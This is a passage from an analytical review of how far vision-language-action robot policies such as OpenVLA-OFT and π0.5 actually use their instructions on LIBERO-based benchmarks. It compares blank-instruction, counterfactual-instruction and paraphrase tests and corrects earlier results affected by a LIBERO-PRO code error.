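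$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\le\frac{1}{k}$$

Whether tasks are mutually exclusive matters because a robot can complete one while doing another. For example, a robot that opens the top drawer and puts the bowl in it has also completed the task "open the top drawer." Since a LIBERO rollout ends once its goal is true, a robot that worked through several tasks would get credit for whichever one it had been asked to do, if it had enough time.

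LIBERO's Goal suite already has this structure, and Hou and Zhao extend it to other LIBERO scenes. For each scene, they list the objects the robot can pick up, the places it can put them, the phrases that distinguish two identical objects, and actions such as opening a drawer. They combine these into new tasks, rather than rewordings of the original, and leave the starting scene unchanged. A new task might change the object ("bowl" to "ramekin"), the destination ("plate" to "stove"), the description that picks out one of two bowls, or the action.

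They check each new task in the simulator to confirm that the robot can grasp the object and reach the destination, and that the success check works. Otherwise a policy could fail because the task was impossible. This leaves 59 new tasks (28 in Spatial scenes, 22 in Object and 9 in Goal) alongside the 40 original ones. The two groups need separate scores, because a policy that completed every original task and none of the new ones would still get 40% overall.

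Hou and Zhao provide training demonstrations for only 16 of the new tasks and keep the other 43 for testing, so a policy that looks up task numbers has no number stored for the test instructions. It could still match a test instruction to a similar one from training and occasionally be right, so success on a few of the 43 tasks is weaker evidence that it understands language than success on most of them.

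Earlier research on images and text had a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues recall an early benchmark of questions about pictures, in which a program could correctly answer 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a ..." by always saying "yes". The designers responded by pairing similar pictures for which the same question had different answers. LangGap instead pairs the same picture with different instructions.

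### Is it wrong to use the scene?

One objection is that real scenes do suggest tasks. A robot facing a sink full of dirty plates will usually be asked to wash them, and a sensible assistant would use that to interpret a mumbled or incomplete request. The scene's usual action is also a legitimate factor in the Bayesian form of the policy. Chen, Yang and colleagues take roughly this view, treating language as a way to resolve ambiguity in the scene and as unnecessary when there is none.

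I think the objection is right about the benchmarks' realism and wrong about what follows from it.

Relying on the scene is harmless as long as the scene suggests the same task as the instruction. But people mostly give instructions when there is a choice of tasks, and the instruction matters most when they want something other than the usual one. A benchmark with one task per scene never tests that case, so a policy that would follow the instruction gets the same score as one that would do the usual task anyway.

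High scores on Spatial, Object and Long therefore show that a policy can perform practised movements, but give almost no evidence either way about whether it understands language. As Jiang and colleagues stress, a capable policy would also score highly. A high score on Goal shows only that the policy can use the text to select among ten known tasks.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a policy can fail for reasons other than language. When Chen, Yang and colleagues gave their policy a different image encoder, success on Goal fell to 37.0%, although the classifier still named the task correctly every time. The policy had the information about which task to do but lacked the visual detail to do it.

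Publishing a text-blind score beside the ordinary one would make these results much easier to interpret and would take only one more training run. Lian and colleagues also recommend collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes. For their trials on a physical arm, they recorded demonstrations with blocks of several colours on the table, so the robot needed the instruction to know which one to pick up.

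## Tests with blank or meaningless instructions

A second way to test a policy without language is to train it with instructions and remove them only at test time. The evaluator keeps the scene and the network's weights the same, replaces the instruction with an empty string or nonsense, and counts how often the robot still completes the task the simulator checks for.

To succeed, the policy must keep moving competently with a text input unlike any in its training, and it must also choose the right task. If $q$ is the probability that it moves competently and $d$ is the probability that it then chooses the right task,

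$$P(\text{success})=q\,d$$

A policy can score near 100% only if it reliably chooses the right task and completes it. A score of 30% is harder to interpret because it could come from a policy that always chooses the right task but usually fails to complete it, or from one that moves perfectly but usually does the wrong task.

### Scores by suite

Two groups have published scores for several policies. Fang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 without instruction text, using the official weights for LIBERO. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave an empty string to five policies, two of which Fang and colleagues also tested. The table shows the success rate without text, followed in brackets by the success rate with the correct instruction.

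| Policy | Tested by | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 83.2% (97.6%) | 98.2% (98.4%) | 10.0% (97.9%) | 85.0% (94.5%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues | 58.0% (92.0%) | 96.0% (100%) | 12.0% (98.0%) | – |
| π0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 68.2% (98.8%) | 56.6% (98.2%) | 10.2% (98.0%) | 71.6% (92.4%) |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 55.0% (91.0%) | 31.6% (91.0%) | 5.8% (92.6%) | 56.6% (86.4%) |
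| π0 | Fang and colleagues | 28.0% (96.8%) | 26.8% (98.8%) | 3.4% (95.8%) | 15.6% (85.2%) |
| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 48.0% (98.0%) | 60.0% (100%) | 10.0% (94.0%) | 28.0% (87.6%) |
| GR00T N1.5 | Grant and colleagues | – | 70.0% (93.0%) | 0.0% (97.0%) | 67.0% (83.0%) |
| SmolVLA | Grant and colleagues | – | 0.0% (89.2%) | – | – |

GR00T's Goal and Long scores come from two different fine-tuned versions, so the gap between those columns is partly due to the change of policy. Grant and colleagues give no blank-instruction score for GR00T on Spatial, where the public version available to them succeeded only 69.2% of the time even when given instructions.

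Without text, Fang and colleagues' policies average 69.1% (OpenVLA-OFT), 51.7% (π0.5) and 18.5% (π0) over the four suites. Excluding Goal, where no policy can do well without an instruction, the averages are 88.8%, 65.5% and 23.5%. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without text averages 91.9% on the same three suites, so OpenVLA-OFT loses only slightly more when its text is removed than it would if it had been trained without text. Fang and colleagues describe all three policies as retaining high performance without language, but that doesn't fit π0, which loses most of its successes in every suite.

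In both groups' tests, OpenVLA-OFT does best on Object, while π0.5 does worst on it, if Goal is excluded. A policy can identify the task in Object from the image, but only if it can distinguish which groceries are present. Using the target's name in the instruction may be easier, and π0.5 may have learned to do that instead. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Do the policies ignore language completely?

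Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran an earlier version of the test. They replaced the instruction with an empty value in all four suites and found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on the Object suite. When they replaced every camera image with a black frame, the models they tested almost never succeeded. They concluded that models tend to "ignore language instructions completely" and that OpenVLA-OFT in practice behaves like a policy with only vision and action.

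The Goal scores contradict this as a general claim. OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, π0, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 all score above 90% on Goal with their instructions and no more than 12% without them, whereas a policy that ignored its instructions would score about 10% either way.

The difference between the two scores is what matters here. The low scores alone would mean little, because even a policy that understands language perfectly can't tell the ten tasks apart when the text is blank.

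OpenVLA-OFT is especially informative because Fang and colleagues used a single version trained on all four suites. That network hardly needs text in Object but can't choose the task without it in Goal. However, Fang and colleagues may have copied the scores with text from Kim and colleagues' published results instead of running the same version again. The average is the same, 97.1%, and two of the scores with text (97.9% and 94.5%) are not multiples of 0.2 points, as 500 rollouts per suite would produce, while all the scores without text are. This hardly affects the conclusion, because Fei and colleagues list an average of 97.6% for a version trained on all four suites, and a policy with that average must score at least 90.4% on Goal even if it is perfect on the other three.

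Fei and colleagues also disagree with the later studies about where OpenVLA-OFT fails. They report a significant drop only on Long, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. Fang and colleagues found a drop of less than 10 points on Long and almost 88 points on Goal, and Grant and colleagues found nearly the same drop on Goal.

The disagreement about Long could come from the choice of version, since Fei and colleagues used several versions of OpenVLA-OFT with different training suites and cameras. Other policies can also do much worse on Long tasks, as X-VLA did when it fell from 87.6% to 28.0%. But the choice of version can't explain a high Goal score without text, because the limit of about one in ten applies to any policy that gets the same text for every task. Either Fei and colleagues' description of the Goal result is mistaken, or some information about the task still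 reached the policy. Chen and colleagues found an error in LIBERO-PRO's code that let such information through. Until someone finds the cause, the 10% and 12% from the two later studies are the better figures for Goal.

A narrower claim does survive. Some policies, above all OpenVLA-OFT, can do the familiar task from the image alone when the image identifies it.

### Nonsense strings and filler words

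Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with nonsense instead of leaving it blank, as others did. In their salad-dressing example, they used the strings "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The movement barely changed, so they infer that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions.

This is a demonstration on one task, with no reported success rate, number of trials or model name. The task comes from the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeds about as often without an instruction as with one. The same strings in a Goal scene would have been a much harder test.

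Grant and colleagues ran something close to that harder test. They replaced the instruction with function words (such as "the" and "of", which name no object or action) and matched its token count. Unlike an empty string, this keeps the rest of the prompt in its usual position. In Goal scenes, π0.5 completed 12 of 150 trials with the function words, against 139 with the true instruction. GR00T N1.5 completed 3 of 100, against 91, and X-VLA completed 2 of 90, against 86. The X-VLA counts exclude one task that it completed even with the function words.

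OpenVLA-OFT completed all 30 trials with the true instruction and 6 of 30 with filler. The six successes were all three trials of two tasks. Success on two of the ten tasks is slightly more than expected from a policy that can't tell them apart. The policy may have completed both goals in one run, or the filler's length may have helped it identify the task, since longer instructions were replaced with longer filler. Three trials per task are too few to support much more speculation.

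The filler results on Goal are similar overall to the blank ones, so the collapse there doesn't depend on the text being empty or the prompt being shorter than usual.

### Failing without text that the task does not require

SmolVLA's score of 0% on Object is the most surprising number in the table because the scene is enough to identify the task. SmolVLA failed all 500 trials with a blank instruction. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 trials with the true instruction and in none with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt. It also failed all 50 trials with length-matched filler, compared with 46 successes with the true instruction.

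One explanation is that SmolVLA learned to choose its task from the text even though it could have used the image (a low $d$ in the formula above). The other is that SmolVLA never saw a blank or meaningless instruction in training, and such an input disrupts its movements whatever task it would have chosen (a low $q$). Both explanations also apply to π0, which falls to 26.8% on Object.

The architecture alone can't be responsible, because the same design can depend completely on its text after one round of fine-tuning and be almost independent of it after another. Grant and colleagues also tested a version of SmolVLA fine-tuned on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tabletop tasks that they divide by difficulty. On the easy tasks, it succeeded in 82% of trials without text and 85% with it. On the hard ones, it succeeded in 41% without text and 62% with it.

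Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary only when the scene is ambiguous. This fits the difference between Object and Goal well for the policies they tested on both. It also fits Meta-World if, as they say, the harder tasks have less distinctive scenes, though those tasks may differ in other ways too. But it doesn't fit SmolVLA, which fails without the text on Object even though the scene is unambiguous. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect varies between models. It would be more accurate to say that policies need the text when the scene is ambiguous, and that some come to depend on it even when the scene alone would be enough.

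Recording where a robot grasps helps to distinguish choosing the wrong object from handling the right one badly. Fang and colleagues did this for π0.5 over 50 trials in scenes from Spatial. With no instruction, the grasps still clustered mainly around the object from the training task. Blank text left π0.5's choice of object mostly intact, so some of its added failures in these scenes may come from poor grasps or placements. The same record for π0 or SmolVLA on Object would show whether they reach for the wrong item, miss the right one, or hardly move.

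### Why the same policy gets different scores

π0.5 succeeds without text in 56.6% of Object trials in Fang and colleagues' test and 31.6% in Grant and colleagues'. Its scores differ by 13 points on Spatial and 15 on Long as well. Both groups used standard LIBERO tasks, so the gaps need some explanation.

The starting scenes may explain part of the gap. Grant and colleagues ran 50 trials of each task, but their software, LeRobot, began all 50 from the same state, so their 500 Object trials cover only ten starting scenes. The standard error of the 31.6% would be about 2 points if the trials were independent, but it could be as large as 15 points if the starting scene fully determined the outcome, and a gap of 25 points would then be much less surprising. Comparisons between conditions within their study are safer, because each condition used the same scenes.

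Starting scenes probably don't explain the whole difference. In a separate batch with five random seeds per task, Grant and colleagues found 22% on Object, even further from Fang and colleagues' figure. Grant and colleagues' π0.5 also scores 5 to 8 points lower than Fang and colleagues' in every suite when it has its instruction, which suggests that the two groups' policies or software differ in ways unrelated to language. The form of the blank could matter too, since a prompt with an empty space for the instruction is a different input from no text at all.

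For OpenVLA-OFT, the groups' scores are close on Object and Goal but not on Spatial, where they are 83.2% and 58.0%. The lower score comes from only 50 trials, but its 95% interval is roughly 44% to 71%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Grant and colleagues used versions fine-tuned on individual suites in at least some of their experiments, while Fang and colleagues used one version trained on all four suites.

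The pattern across suites is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Both groups find that success on Goal collapses for every policy they tested there, that OpenVLA-OFT needs almost no text on Object, and that π0.5 falls between these extremes on the suites where the scene identifies the task.

### Success without text does not prove that the text is ignored

OpenVLA-OFT scores 98.2% on Object without an instruction and 98.4% with one. This shows what the policy does when the text is missing, but not that instructions have no effect in these scenes. A policy that follows any instruction it receives, and does the scene's usual task when it receives none, would get the same two scores.

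Grant and colleagues could identify the type of prompt from the models' internal values with over 99% accuracy, so a blank instruction does affect the network, though not necessarily the arm's movements. To tell whether a policy ignores the text or has a sensible default, researchers need a counterfactual instruction, such as an order to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot has learned to pick up the salad dressing.

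## Tests with a different instruction in the same scene

A policy that succeeds with a blank instruction may be ignoring language, or it may have a sensible default for when it gets no instruction. A counterfactual instruction distinguishes the two by specifying a new task in a scene that still suggests the source task. A policy that has a sensible default but follows instructions should switch to the new task. A policy that ignores its text will carry on with the source task and score about zero, because the simulator now checks the new goal.

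A policy that acts only from habit can succeed when the instruction is blank, but it fails when given a different instruction in the same scene. A policy can also fail this test because it is clumsy, so the grounding rate matters as much as the success rate.

Fei and colleagues ran an early version of this test, which they call goal replacement. They changed both the instruction and the goal that the simulator checks, from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and OpenVLA-OFT did especially badly. In the rollouts they looked at, the policies still tended to perform the original task.

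They don't report how often that happened. Their goal replacement result also calls for caution, because their blank-instruction result on Goal is hard to explain unless some information about the original task reached the policy. If such information also reached the policy in the goal replacement test, it would push success towards zero even if the policy understood the instruction.

### LIBERO-CF

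Fang and colleagues designed a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, around this failure. It gives new, feasible instructions in LIBERO's existing layouts, with 50 trials for each of 50 tasks:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in the original tasks.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the one the robot learned to take in that scene.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) has longer tasks with new targets.
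- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) asks for objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The letters stand for "out of distribution".

Each rollout gets a "faithful" score for the task in the instruction and a "biased" score for the source task. Both scores consist of a grounding rate and a success rate. The table gives the averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Touched the source task's object | Completed the new task | Completed the source task |
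|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100% because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. In CF-Spatial, for instance, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the source task's object in 37.1%.

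In the scores underlying the table, OpenVLA-OFT completes the source task on Object scenes in 98.4% of trials with the correct instruction, 98.2% with no instruction, and 97.6% when the instruction names a different object. This answers the question from the blank-instruction tests, since even a clear instruction doesn't override the policy's default behavior. The policy is effectively language-blind in these scenes, but the same network can't do the Goal tasks without text. Language blindness is therefore better described as a property of a policy in a particular kind of scene than of the policy as a whole.

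The other policies fall in between, and Fang and colleagues describe the problem as a spectrum. On Spatial scenes, OpenVLA-OFT kept the most success with a blank instruction, followed by π0.5 and then π0. The order reversed with new instructions in CF-Spatial, where OpenVLA-OFT touched the named object in 6.8% of trials, π0.5 in 39.3% and π0 in 70.9%. So π0's poor scores without text, which looked like fragility, were partly a sign that it uses its instruction. In the other three suites, however, π0.5 did better than π0.

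X-VLA has the highest average because of one suite, CF-Long, where it completed 47.6% of trials and touched the named object in about 98%, a figure inferred from its average. It completed 3.2%, 0.0% and 4.4% of trials in the other three suites.

Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials in CF-Spatial scenes. With the source task's instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around that task's object. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both the named object and the source task's object. The instruction evidently steers the arm towards the new target, but often too weakly, as the Bayesian form of the policy would suggest when the scene strongly favours one action. Their proposed remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance, strengthens the instruction's effect while the robot is running.

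### Removing the familiar object

Fang and colleagues removed the usual target from the CF-Spatial scenes without changing the instructions. If the usual target draws the robot away from the named one, removing it should help the robot follow the instruction.

| Policy | Touched the named object, before and after | Completed the new task, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
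| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

The result for π0.5 is the most useful. It completed these tasks in over half of the trials when the familiar object was absent, but in under a quarter when that object was present. The instruction and the required movement were the same, so most of the difference must come from which object it reached for.

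Some of the improvement may be due to chance. When its usual target is gone, a robot that picks up whatever is left and puts it in the usual place will sometimes be right. This matters most for OpenVLA-OFT, whose 31.9% could come without any use of the instruction. Running the emptied scenes with a blank instruction would show how often the gripper touches the named object by chance.

With the familiar object gone, π0.5 still didn't touch the named object in 31.5% of trials. The familiar object therefore explains a large part of the failure in these scenes, but not all of it.

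### LangGap

Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on LangGap's 40 original and 59 new tasks, with 20 trials each. It completed 93.8% of the original trials and 21.4% of the new ones. They divide the new tasks by which part of the instruction changed:

| Change | Example | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Destination | Put it on the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0 of 260 (0%) |
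| Description | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving a bowl | 3 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction. However, comparing its score of zero on destination changes with its scores on the other three kinds of change is unfair, because each kind was tested in a different mix of scenes. Twelve of the 13 destination tasks use Spatial scenes, where π0.5 does almost as badly when the object changes, with 3 successes in 160 trials. Its higher overall score for object changes comes from the Goal scenes (54 of 160) and the Object scenes (166 of 440). The only destination task outside Spatial is in Goal, and although π0.5 failed all 20 trials of it, one task is too little evidence to rank destinations below objects.

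The Spatial result does fit the theory. Every task in that suite moves a bowl to a plate, so a policy has no reason to learn the word "bowl" or "plate". The bowl's location varies between tasks, but π0.5 also did poorly when the instruction described the other of two identical bowls, and nine of its 11 successes came from a single task. In training, the layout alone identifies the correct bowl, so a policy can ignore the description of its location too.

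Hou and Zhao also say that current VLAs largely ignore their instructions, which is too strong for π0.5 on the evidence of their own Object scores. It completed all the original Object tasks and 37.7% of the 22 new tasks that start from the same ten scenes. If a rollout completes only one task, a text-blind policy's success rates can't add up to more than 1 per scene, or 10 over the ten scenes. For π0.5 they add up to about 18.3:

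$$10\times1.00+22\times0.377\approx18.3$$

Success on individual object-change tasks ranges from 0% to 80%. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeds when the new instruction happens to match a pattern from training. The drawer results fit this explanation. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials, the top drawer in 6 and the bottom drawer in none. Of the ten Goal tasks in training, one is to open the middle drawer, another is to put a bowl in the top drawer, and none involves the bottom drawer. The tests took place in Spatial scenes, so π0.5 may have used the instruction to carry over a behaviour it learned from the Goal suite. With only three drawer tasks, though, the pattern could also reflect how easy each drawer is to reach.

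LangGap's scores for other policies are weaker evidence of how well they follow language. π0 completed 8.6% of the new tasks, SmolVLA 6.4%, and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, 2.7%. But these versions completed only 48.3%, 38.0% and 47.5% of the original tasks. π0 usually scores above 90% on those, so something was wrong with the version or its set-up even with the original instructions.

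### The error in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO has two tests that change the instruction. The Semantic test rewords the instruction without changing the task. The Task test replaces the target object or the action, for example by asking for a bowl instead of a bottle. Zhou and colleagues used only objects and actions that appear in the training set. The scene is less strictly fixed than in LangGap because a Task variant can include a different set of objects.

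In Zhou and colleagues' original results on Goal, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on many tasks in the Task test, and π0.5 scored a few per cent at best. All three scored about as well as usual in the Semantic test. Zhou and colleagues took the low Task scores as a sign that the policies had memorized fixed movements, and interpreted the Semantic scores as an illusion of robustness caused by overfitting.

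The error in the released code explains both results just as well. The code took the instruction from the file's name, which kept the old wording, so the policy received the original instruction in both tests. In the Task test, however, the simulator checked the new goal.

Suppose the original task was to put the bowl on the plate, and the new one is to put it on the stove. A policy that follows instructions perfectly receives the old sentence, so it puts the bowl on the plate and fails. A policy that has memorized the movement and ignores all text does the same. Both score zero in the Task test, and both repeat the ordinary task in the Semantic test, so the uncorrected scores can't be used to tell them apart.

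Chen and colleagues report that LIBERO-PRO's maintainers acknowledged the mistake in issue 14 of the code repository and recommended reading the instruction from the language field inside the file. The mistake affects the Semantic and Task scores of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 in the original LIBERO-PRO paper, along with any later scores on those two tests from the unfixed code. It doesn't affect the tests that change the objects' appearance or positions, because those keep the original instruction. It shouldn't affect the test with a new environment either, but Chen and colleagues couldn't run that test because the public release lacks the necessary files.

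The mistake may also undermine the demonstration in which a robot reached for the salad dressing despite an instruction made of random letters. If Zhou and colleagues supplied those letters through the same code, the policy would have received its normal sentence instead, which would explain why the robot moved normally.

### The corrected scores

With the fix in place, Chen and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite for each of two policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. They used one version of π0.5 for all the suites and a separate version of GR00T-N1.7 for each suite.

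| Policy | Test | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| π0.5 | Task, corrected | 53.0% | 11.0% | 21.2% | 17.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Task, corrected | 51.4% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Most of the drop in success remains after the correction, with π0.5 falling from 96.3% to 25.6% on average across the suites and GR00T from 93.1% to 20.2%. But the claim of a total collapse was wrong. π0.5's Goal score is now 21.2% instead of a few per cent, and both policies succeed in about half of the Spatial trials. The earlier high Semantic scores were roughly right, since π0.5 scores at least 90.8% in every suite when it actually receives the reworded instructions.

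GR00T scores within a point of 10% on Object, Goal and Long, as it would if it passed one task almost every time and failed the other nine. Similarly, it may pass about five of the ten Spatial tasks. If so, the scores might depend largely on how many new goals a familiar movement happens to satisfy, and they would overstate how often the policy adapts to a new instruction. Success rates for individual tasks would show whether this is right.

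The Goal scores matter most for choosing between explanations. Fang and colleagues' explanation, that the policy defaults to the one task it learned in a scene, fits the Object scores well but not the Goal scores, because the Goal scene doesn't favour any single task. GR00T completes 94.2% of the ordinary Goal trials, so it clearly responds to the ten trained instructions, yet it completes only 10.0% when given a different instruction. LIBERO-CF has no suite of Goal scenes, so it largely misses this kind of failure. A policy that uses the instruction to select a trained behaviour would produce both scores, and Chen and colleagues' labels of individual rollouts show that π0.5 often performs a different trained task.

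### Why the benchmarks disagree

All three benchmarks tested π0.5 with new instructions in scenes from the same source, but the success rates vary a great deal.

| Benchmark | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-CF | 24.4% | 5.8% | – | 15.8% |
| LangGap | 5.9% | 37.7% | 30.0% | – |
| LIBERO-PRO Task, corrected | 53.0% | 11.0% | 21.2% | 17.0% |

Spatial is the hardest suite in LangGap (5.9%) and the easiest in LIBERO-PRO (53.0%). With hundreds of trials on each side, chance can't explain the difference. Policy quality is also unlikely to explain it, because both groups' versions of π0.5 complete at least 97% of the ordinary Spatial trials.

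The choice of new tasks is the more likely cause. LangGap's Spatial tasks mostly change the object or the destination, and π0.5 almost never succeeded at either kind. LIBERO-PRO's Spatial tasks must include many that are easier for it, or that its familiar movement already satisfies. GR00T's nearly identical score of 51.4% supports this, because two quite different policies would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the tasks divided into ones that both can pass and ones that neither can.

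π0.5 therefore has no single rate of following new instructions. Its success rate falls by at least 45 percentage points in every suite these benchmarks cover, but the size of the drop depends on what the designers changed.

### Are the new tasks just too hard?

All these tests require the robot to do something it has not practised in that scene, so a low success rate could come from a lack of skill rather than a failure to understand language. The robot might understand the instruction but fail to grip an awkward object or reach an unfamiliar spot.

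Chen and colleagues tested part of this with a scripted program that reads the target's name in the instruction, gets the objects' exact positions from the simulator, and runs a fixed pick-and-place routine. It succeeded in 90 of 100 trials of the corrected Task test on Object, where π0.5 scored 11.0%. So the right instruction now reaches the robot, and the arm can physically do most of these tasks. But the program didn't have to find anything in a camera image or learn how to move, so its success doesn't show that π0.5 has the skill to do them. Chen and colleagues present it as a check on the test, and it covers only one suite.

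The grounding rates are better evidence about the policy. If π0.5 understood the instruction but lacked the skill, it should usually reach the named object and then drop or misplace it. In CF-Object, it touched the named object in only 11.4% of trials. It touched the source task's object in 68.8% and completed the source task in 66.8%. It completed the wrong task too often for poor handling of groceries to explain its failures.

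The averages over all four LIBERO-CF suites support the same conclusion. π0.5 failed 86.8% of the trials. Assuming that every success involved touching the named object, π0.5 touched the object but didn't complete the task in 17.6% of all trials. So in about 80% of its failures, the gripper never touched the named object. The share is 79% for π0, 73% for X-VLA and 96% for OpenVLA-OFT.

The unfamiliarity of the objects doesn't explain much either. In CF-OOD, whose targets never appeared in fine-tuning, all four policies touched the named object more often than in CF-Object. X-VLA did so in 27.3% of CF-OOD trials and 1.4% of CF-Object trials. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite. However, the scenes differ between the two suites, so these results don't show that unseen objects are easier.

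Skill still matters once the robot has reached the right object. On average, π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of tasks and completed 13.2%, or 43% of those in which it touched the object. Its success rate would have been 43% if it had always reached the right object and then done equally well, and 30.8% if it had chosen objects as it did but handled them perfectly. Both estimates are rough, because the tasks in which it found the object may have been the easier ones.

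The balance also varies between policies. In CF-Spatial, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and completed the task in 34.4%, so more than half of its failures came after it touched the right object. A benchmark that reported only the completion rate would make π0 look much worse at following instructions than it is.

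## Tests with reworded, negated and impossible instructions

Besides counterfactual instructions, evaluators have tried instructions that reword the same task, instructions that change how the robot should move, and instructions that it should not carry out at all. The correct response differs between these tests, so an arm that moves exactly as before has responded correctly to a paraphrase but wrongly to an order not to act.

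### Rewording that keeps the task

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on LIBERO instructions rewritten to be richer and more complex. In some of them, they replaced a keyword with a commonsense description.

| Policy | Original wording | Rewritten | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 49.7 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 33.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 63.3% | 22.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 15.6 |
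| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all suites | 97.6% | 83.6% | 14.0 |

The other five policies lost between 17 and 35 points, and the average loss over all ten was 25.3 points. Fei and colleagues call the impact minor because, of the seven kinds of change they tried, only new backgrounds caused a smaller loss. The impact is minor only relative to the other changes, since OpenVLA lost almost two thirds of its successes.

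They considered three explanations for OpenVLA-OFT's small drop: it understands language well, it matches a few keywords, or it hardly uses the text. They thought keyword matching unlikely because replacing the keywords did little harm. After testing the model with blank instructions, they concluded that it hardly uses the text.

The scores don't fit a policy that ignores its text, because rewriting the instructions lowered success from 97.6% to 83.6%. The policy must also have got some usable information from the rewritten instructions. If the four suites have about equal weight, an average of 83.6% requires at least 34% on Goal, even with perfect scores on the other three. Without usable text, a policy can reach only about 10% on Goal.

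Chen and colleagues found much smaller losses with the paraphrases in LIBERO-PRO, after fixing a code error that had kept those paraphrases from reaching the policy. π0.5 succeeded in 98.0% of trials on Spatial, 99.0% on Object, 94.6% on Goal and 90.8% on Long, always within two points of its ordinary score. GR00T-N1.7 lost the most on Spatial, falling from 93.6% to 88.8%. On a physical arm, a policy with standard fine-tuning succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with paraphrased instructions. The same policy succeeded in all 40 trials under the training conditions and in 3 of 40 when the objects were in unfamiliar positions.

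The two benchmarks use different sentences and test different policies, so it isn't clear whether π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 handle language better or just had easier paraphrases. Results from a third benchmark, LIBERO-Para, suggest that the paraphrases were easier. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIBERO-Para's paraphrases can substantially lower success on Goal, where a policy that misreads the sentence can't work out the task from the scene.

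Translation is a harsher test because it keeps the meaning but changes nearly all the words. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO into ten languages and found that success fell by 30 to 50% with non-English instructions. In Fang and colleagues' results, OpenVLA-OFT lost 28 points and π0.5 lost 45 when they received no text. Some policies may therefore do little better with a foreign-language instruction than with none, though the comparison is rough because the policies and versions may differ.

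Dong and colleagues also examined each task step by step. Some steps depended strongly on language and accounted for most of the failures, while others barely depended on it. One would expect this if the instruction matters mainly when the robot has a choice to make.

### Why a paraphrase can do more harm than a blank

OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing on the Object suite when its instruction is missing, but it loses around 15 points on average across the four suites when the instruction is reworded. This is partly because the average includes the Goal suite, where the policy needs the instruction. Rewording can also lower performance in scenes where the policy doesn't need an instruction.

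Grant and colleagues put the wrong object's name in the instruction and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. On Object, GR00T N1.5 did so in 50% of trials with the wrong name, compared with 70% with a blank. On Long, the figures were 47% and 67%. This test doesn't measure how the policy handles paraphrases, and some of the additional failures may be trials in which the robot correctly went for the named object. The additional failures still show that words can make a policy depart from its default behavior.

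Under the Bayesian form of the policy, a misread paraphrase could have the same effect. Suppose the scene gives 70% probability to moving the bowl and 30% to moving the plate. A blank instruction fits both actions equally well, so the policy moves the bowl 70% of the time. Now suppose the instruction asks for the bowl in unfamiliar words, and the policy gives those words a likelihood of 0.2 for the bowl and 0.8 for the plate. The products are $0.7\times0.2=0.14$ for the bowl and $0.3\times0.8=0.24$ for the plate, so the policy moves the bowl only $0.14/(0.14+0.24)\approx37\%$ of the time. Unfamiliar text may also disturb the movement, whichever object the policy has chosen.

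If a policy succeeds on Object without text, a good paraphrase score there is therefore almost no evidence of grounding. On Goal, a good score shows that the policy treats two wordings as equivalent, but a lookup policy would do the same. π0.5 scores 94.6% on Goal with paraphrases but only 21.2% with new tasks, so its tolerance of new wording isn't evidence that it can work out new requests.

### New verbs, and instructions cut short or joined together

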